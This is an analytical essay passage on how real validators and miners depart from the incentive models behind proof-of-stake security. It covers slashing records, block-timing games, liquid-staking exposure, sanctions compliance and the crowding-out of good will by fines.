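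Limiting how fast validators can leave makes such attacks less attractive. At Ethereum's current limit, half the stake would need more than a year to leave, so an attacker would have to bear losses for much longer, and users would have time to organise a version of the ledger that excludes the attacker. But victims also keep losing money while they wait to leave. Buterin warns that an attacker who can convincingly announce an attack in advance may scare others into leaving before the attack has cost anything.

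Once the victims have left, none wants to return alone and face the same losses. Buterin therefore suggests letting validators join on condition that enough others do. Suppose 1,000 are active and five more offer to join if the total reaches 1,001, 1,003, 1,004, 1,004 and 1,006 respectively. The software can admit the first four together, since they bring the total to 1,004, but not the fifth, who would bring it only to 1,005. After an attack, thousands of validators could make such offers and return together in large enough numbers to outvote the attacker.

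## How real participants depart from the model

In Buterin's model of discouragement attacks, validators leave as soon as their rewards fall too low and return when enough others offer to return. The sixth premise of the argument for deposits likewise assumes that those who decide whether to cheat bear the loss and act on it. Records from live networks show many participants who don't fit these assumptions. Some turn down profits, some risk other people's money, some worry more about the law than about their deposits, and a few want to do damage regardless of what they lose.

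### Whom slashing has hit

By mid-2026 Ethereum had slashed 573 validator keys in 151 events, according to Rated's *Slashings*, a public tracker. Three companies, Kraken, Bitcoin Suisse and Ankr, account for 257 of those keys. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashed validators up to May 2023, 230 for contradictory votes and 18 for contradictory blocks. Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana* puts the total at 484 by May 2025, less than 0.05% of all validators.

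Nobody seems to have counted how many of these cases were accidents. Helius reports that they were typically operator mistakes or software bugs, often a single error that affected many validators at once. The clearest exception is the validator in the April 2023 exploit, whose owner signed two blocks on purpose.

The best-documented accident happened on 10 September 2025 and involved SSV, a system that divides a validator's key among several operators so that one faulty machine cannot sign alone. According to SSV Labs' post-mortem, monitors detected one slashed validator at 11:51 and another 39 about an hour and a half later. All 39 belonged to Ankr, which had mistakenly started a second copy of them outside SSV during maintenance. The two copies signed conflicting votes. Ankr shut everything down within minutes of hearing from SSV Labs, but the software had already imposed the penalties.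 The cause of the first case remained unclear. SSV's logs contained only one of the two signatures, so somebody had probably used the key elsewhere.

CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* put one validator's loss at 0.3 ether, about $1,300, and the total at $52,000 if the others lost as much. The total is probably too high, because under the rules in force since May 2025, a validator with 32 ether loses about 0.058 ether for an isolated mistake, and 40 of them would have lost about $10,000. Under the old rules, Bitcoin Suisse's accident in November 2023 cost nearly 100 validators almost $200,000 in total.

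This record is a fair guide to *e*, the chance that an honest participant loses a deposit by mistake, but it hardly helps to estimate *p*, the chance that a penalty reaches an attacker. Rated lists 92 slashed keys in the latest year, out of roughly a million validators, or about one in 10,000. Even if every mistake cost an entire $100,000 deposit, an honest owner would lose only about $10 a year on average, so accidents do little to weaken the deterrent.

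Slashing penalties may affect how people run their machines. An automatic backup that starts too early gets a validator slashed, so a cautious operator may prefer to be offline for an hour rather than use one. Still, this caution is useful, because conflicting votes from a third of the stake would do the same damage whether or not anyone intended them.

### Penalties for failing together

Ethereum's main slashing penalty grows with the amount of stake slashed at around the same time. Large operators therefore have a reason not to run all their validators on one system, where a single mistake can affect them all.

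Buterin's *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* proposes a similar incentive for ordinary missed votes. He first checked whether validators with the same operator fail together. He counted brief failures, in which a validator missed a vote after voting correctly in the previous epoch. Pairs with the same operator failed in the same 12-second slot 14.9 million times, compared with 8.4 million when he replaced each validator with a random one that had a similar failure rate. For longer outages, pairs with the same operator failed together only 7% more often than the random replacements.

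His proposal would multiply the fine for a missed vote by the number of votes missing in that slot divided by the recent average, capped at four. If 30 votes are usually missing and one operator's broken connection removes another 60, everyone who misses a vote in that slot pays three times the usual fine.

On past data, the new rule had a small effect. Under a flat fine, operators with 10 to 300 validators paid 1.42 times as much as the largest ones. Buterin says the new rule would reduce this to about 1.3, but the figures in his table give 1.40. With a stricter definition of a missed vote, the ratio fell from 1.17 to 1.10.

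Validator operators raised several objections in the discussion that followed. Large companies can best afford separate systems and round-the-clock staff, so they might adapt more easily than the home users the rule is meant to help. Operators in Africa and Latin America, whose votes already arrive late more often, could appear to be failing together. Since about three companies build nearly all blocks, a fault at one of them could raise everyone's fines.

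### Profits left on the table

An Ethereum validator is supposed to publish its block at the start of its slot. The others vote when they receive it, or after four seconds if it hasn't arrived. A validator that waits can collect higher bids for the right to order transactions. *Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) estimated that each second of waiting was worth 0.0065 ether, and found that blocks signed within the first two seconds still got almost all the votes. Yet validators typically signed after 0.77 seconds, and about three quarters of that delay came from the signing process, so they apparently weren't delaying on purpose.

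On these figures, waiting until the two-second mark would have added about $14 per block at the time. The owner of a single validator, proposing four or five blocks a year, gave up about $65 a year, while a company with a tenth of all validators gave up nearly $4 million. Inertia is a good explanation for why the single owner didn't wait, but a poor one for a company losing millions. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues suggested that validators did not know about the opportunity or that social norms held them back, and warned that neither was a sustainable safeguard.

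*On Attestations, Block Propagation, and Timing Games* found in August 2024 that Kiln, a staking company, was publishing blocks 3 to 3.5 seconds into the slot. About 10% of the 32,000 validators due to vote then chose the wrong block. Other companies' validators, including Lido's and Kraken's, did worse than usual on Kiln's blocks, while Kiln's own did better. So Kiln was earning more partly at the expense of validators that followed the rules.

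Most operators have not followed. ethPandaOps' *Timing Games* (2026) compared the arrival times of blocks from 453 operators over a week in January 2026, and only 18 were more than two standard deviations later than average. Because this measure compares operators with one another, it would miss a general drift towards later blocks.

Kiln's co-founder Ernest Oppetit admitted to Blockworks that the company had delayed blocks "for a period" on Solana, another large proof-of-stake network. He said Kiln had stopped but many others had not, and he blamed rules under which fast validators earn less. Disapproval seems to have some effect on a company with a reputation to protect.

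Self-interest helps explain why selfish mining is rare. A selfish pool loses money until the software makes mining easier, and *When Does Being Selfish Pay Off?* (Finkbeiner, Shaw and Almashaqbeh, 2026) calculates that the pool typically needs tens of weeks to break even. Few pools would count on their members staying that long. The paper also finds that paying other miners to help can make the strategy profitable up to 15 times sooner, so this obstacle may not last.

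The best case that decency keeps some participants from attacking comes from Bitcoin's first two years. In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) used traces left by the mining software to work out which addresses belonged to the same person. They found that 64 people or groups had mined most of the coins mined before the price reached $1 in February 2011. One of them could have carried out a majority attack during five six-hour periods in October 2010, and 28 miners, not counting Nakamoto, at some point found most of the blocks in a run of six or more, but none of them attacked.

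Some of those runs must have been luck. A miner with 30% of the computing power finds at least four of the next six blocks about 7% of the time, but could not have known in advance when that would happen. There was also little to steal, because hardly anyone sold anything for bitcoins before May 2010. The miner who had the opportunity in October had mined 188,150 coins, which an attack might have made worthless. Nakamoto had predicted that such a person would find it more profitable to play by the rules. Self-interest therefore explains these miners' restraint about as well as altruism does.

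Blackburn and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which players take turns with a growing prize, and each can pass or end the game by taking a larger share. Suppose the prize starts at 1 and doubles with every pass, the taker gets three times its current value, and there are four rounds. If everyone passes, each player ends up with 16, but the last player can get 24 by taking instead. The third player expects this and so takes 12 rather than be left with 8, and the same reasoning leads the first player to take 3. In the experiment, however, people passed most of the time, even when they could not benefit from it. They also passed more often when each round brought a new anonymous player than when two people alternated, although the payoffs were the same. Laboratory stakes are small, though, and participants cannot hire a team to look for a better strategy.

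### Other people's deposits

*Your Loss is My Gain* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2026) reports that staking pools hold about half of all staked ether. In liquid staking, customers deposit ether with a service, which passes it to companies that run validators. The service gives customers tokens that represent their deposits, which they can sell at any time. Tzinas and Zindros (2023) describe this as a principal–agent problem, in which the person who runs the validator has different interests from the person whose money is at risk.

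Dordal i Carreras, Heesen and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Liquid Staking and the Control-Exposure Wedge*, compared how much capital each service required as protection for its customers in December 2025:

| Service | Share of all staked ether | Capital that must absorb losses first, per ether staked |
|---|---|---|
| Lido, operators it selects | 24.2% (with the row below) | None |
| Lido, open to anyone | | 0.075 |
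| ether.fi | 7.6% | None |
| Rocket Pool | 1.7% | 0.325 |
| StakeWise, standard | 1.0% (all of StakeWise) | 0.131 |

If slashing destroyed a 32-ether deposit, a Rocket Pool operator would bear about 10 ether of the loss, while an operator selected by Lido would bear none.

An attacker could exploit this. Suppose an attack needs $3 billion of stake, slashing would destroy all of it, and a liquid-staking service with a 7.5% bond already holds $6 billion from honest operators. The attacker stakes $3 billion through the service, leaves $225 million locked as the bond, and sells the tokens that represent the rest. If buyers suspect nothing, the attack costs $225 million instead of $3 billion. If buyers are certain the attack is coming, they will pay only two thirds of the tokens' face value, because slashing would destroy a third of the stake behind them. The attacker then loses $1.15 billion,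 and the other customers lose the remaining $1.85 billion. So even accurate pricing restores only part of the deterrent. The tokens' price in ether also cannot reflect a fall in the value of ether itself, which would hurt everyone who holds it.

Dordal i Carreras and colleagues find that staking services would rather prevent attacks, since they earn their income from fees and attacks drive honest operators away. But they find that a bond may not be enough to prevent them, and that a service may have to choose its operators. Lido chooses the operators for most of its stake. So for close to a quarter of Ethereum's stake, the main safeguard against a dishonest operator is Lido's judgement of the companies it admits, which makes Lido a trusted party.

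Yang and colleagues describe how an attacker could profit from the customers' exposure without being slashed. The attacker manipulates the choice of block proposers to reduce a rival pool's income and bets against that pool's token. In the paper's simulations, an attacker with 20% of the stake cut the blocks of an equally large pool by about 8.3%, and the bet paid off more than half the time for three of the tokens studied. The weak point is the assumption that lower income will hurt the token's price. They found that tokens of pools with higher returns rose more over the next 180 days, but part of that link exists because many of these tokens accumulate rewards, which raises their price regardless of what investors think of the pool.

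Operators who work for others also have to decide how much effort to give each network. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Decentralization*, collected 35 survey responses and seven interviews, mostly from people who run validators on Cosmos, a family of linked proof-of-stake networks. Operators typically worked on several networks and put more effort into some than others. Some also said that a network's founding organisation can push validators out by moving the coins it has delegated. Operators who depend on those coins have to please the organisation as well as avoid slashing. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it is drawn from the people whose decisions the theory describes.

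### Validators who answer to the law

In August 2022, the American sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that mixes coins to hide where they came from. By November, about 80% of Ethereum's blocks complied with the sanctions, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. Most of this compliance came through the relays that pass blocks from builders to validators. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that relays that promised to comply at first supplied more than 80% of the blocks delivered through relays, although all of them let some forbidden transactions through.

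A deposit does not deter a validator from deliberately leaving out a transaction, because no program can prove that the omission was deliberate. By leaving it out, the validator gives up a small fee and avoids a possible prosecution.

The sanctions delayed payments without stopping them. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) measured a median wait of 14.9 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.9 seconds for others. One willing validator is enough to include a payment, so a payment that four blocks in five exclude still gets in after a minute on average. A majority of validators could keep it out permanently only by also rejecting other validators' blocks that contain it.

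The share of compliant blocks later fell to 27% as validators switched to relays that did not filter. The Defiant quotes a Twitter user who had stopped using Flashbots' software on principle and admitted that this was "less profitable".

US sanctions on Tornado Cash affected its users more than Ethereum's validators. The program never stopped working, but *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that activity collapsed after the sanctions and that the pools for large sums emptied first. Activity had not recovered by June 2025, three months after the United States lifted the sanctions.

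Fear of prosecution can deter a validator that is a registered company from attacking the ledger, but it can also make the company quicker than other validators to censor transactions when a government asks.

### Thieves who destroyed the money

In June 2025, hackers took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. A group called Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility (Weiss, 2025, *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million*). The thieves sent the coins to addresses containing long strings of readable text. An address normally comes from a private key and looks random, and each chosen character multiplies the number of keys one has to try. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the analytics firm Elliptic as saying that nobody could have found keys for text this long, so the thieves had "effectively burned the funds" to send a political message.

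The theft shows that people with the skill to steal $90 million may not want it, although they robbed a company rather than attacking a ledger, and giving up stolen money is easier than giving up one's own. A deposit cannot make an attack unattractive to such people if they can afford to lose it, but it still stops those who can't. Ninety million dollars is less than 1% of the $26.6 billion that validators would forfeit for finalising conflicting blocks on Ethereum, but hundreds of times what it cost to rewrite Ethereum Classic in August 2020.

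### Networks with and without automatic slashing

If validators are honest because of slashing, networks without it should have more trouble. The largest such network is Solana, which had never slashed a validator as of May 2025, according to Helius. Its users relied instead on the threat of restarting the network without an offender's stake.

Solana's developers were then preparing a program that would record proof of double-signing without punishing it. A further proposal, still under discussion, would have added penalties. Nobody would lose anything if less than about 1% of the stake misbehaved at the same time. Above that, with *v* as the share of stake at fault, each offender would lose a fraction

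[3(*v* − 0.01)]²

of its stake. If 10% of the stake were at fault, that would be 7.3%, compared with 30% under Ethereum's rule. Cardano, another large network, introduced staking in 2020 without slashing and without locking up anyone's coins.

Most Cosmos networks have automatic penalties. By default, a validator that signs two blocks at the same height loses 5% of its stake and can never return under the same key. One that misses more than 95% of the last 10,000 blocks loses 0.01%. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* gives a range from 0.01% to 100%. These penalties apply to the people who back a validator as well as to the validator, though reforms planned for 2026 were to change how backers are treated.

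In September 2022, a Solana validator accidentally double-signed when its main and spare machines ran at the same time. The conflicting blocks brought the network down, and the developers fixed the software. Ethereum has had many similar accidents despite slashing, so the penalty evidently doesn't prevent them all.

These comparisons give little support to the view that automatic slashing is necessary, but they do not refute it, because the networks differ in many other ways and Solana's validators could lose their stake in a restart.

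### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties and rewards may also weaken any good will people started with. In the standard experiment, published as *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a fine of about $3 for lateness. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the extra time as something they could buy. In a Swiss survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), about half the residents of one area said they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, but only a quarter did when offered compensation.

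The evidence from blockchains is indirect. Helius counted 12,580 penalties on 57 Cosmos networks, of which 12,143 were for being offline and only 111 for double-signing. Some validators who want to close down switch off their machines and accept the 0.01% fine as the cost of leaving, much as the Haifa parents did with their fine. But nobody knows whether these validators would have left more considerately without a fine, because there was no earlier period without one to compare.

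The objection that fines crowd out good will applies best to small fines for carelessness. Few people would regard losing an entire deposit as a reasonable price for signing two conflicting blocks. Fines can also only crowd out good will that already exists, and a staking company that competes on returns may never have had much. Designers have more reason to worry where volunteers matter, as with the people who look for contradictory votes on Ethereum without pay.

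### What the absence of attacks shows

Nobody has finalised conflicting blocks on Ethereum since its proof-of-stake chain started in December 2020. That record is reassuring but short. Even if an attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would be a 53% chance of six years without one.

An absence of attacks also does not show which safeguard is working. Validators may be honest, cheating may take too long to organise, the people who could cheat may fear prison, or they may stand to lose more than they would gain. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at situations in which they predict different behaviour.

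Late blocks are the most informative case because delaying a block was profitable, legal and not punished by slashing. Purely self-interested large operators would have done it, but in 2023 they mostly did not. By 2024 at least one was doing it openly. Operators did therefore behave well without the threat of a penalty, but they first stopped doing so where a professional operator had the most to gain.

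Attacks on small proof-of-work currencies such as Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic cost little compared with what a thief could take, and attackers came back repeatedly. Most miners were honest, but one person with rented machines could still carry out an attack.

Ethereum has never faced a comparable test. An attack on its finality would be expensive, hard to coordinate and probably criminal, and many of the people in a position to attempt it run well-known companies. Ethereum's record doesn't show that any one of these obstacles was necessary, because the others may have been enough to prevent an attack.
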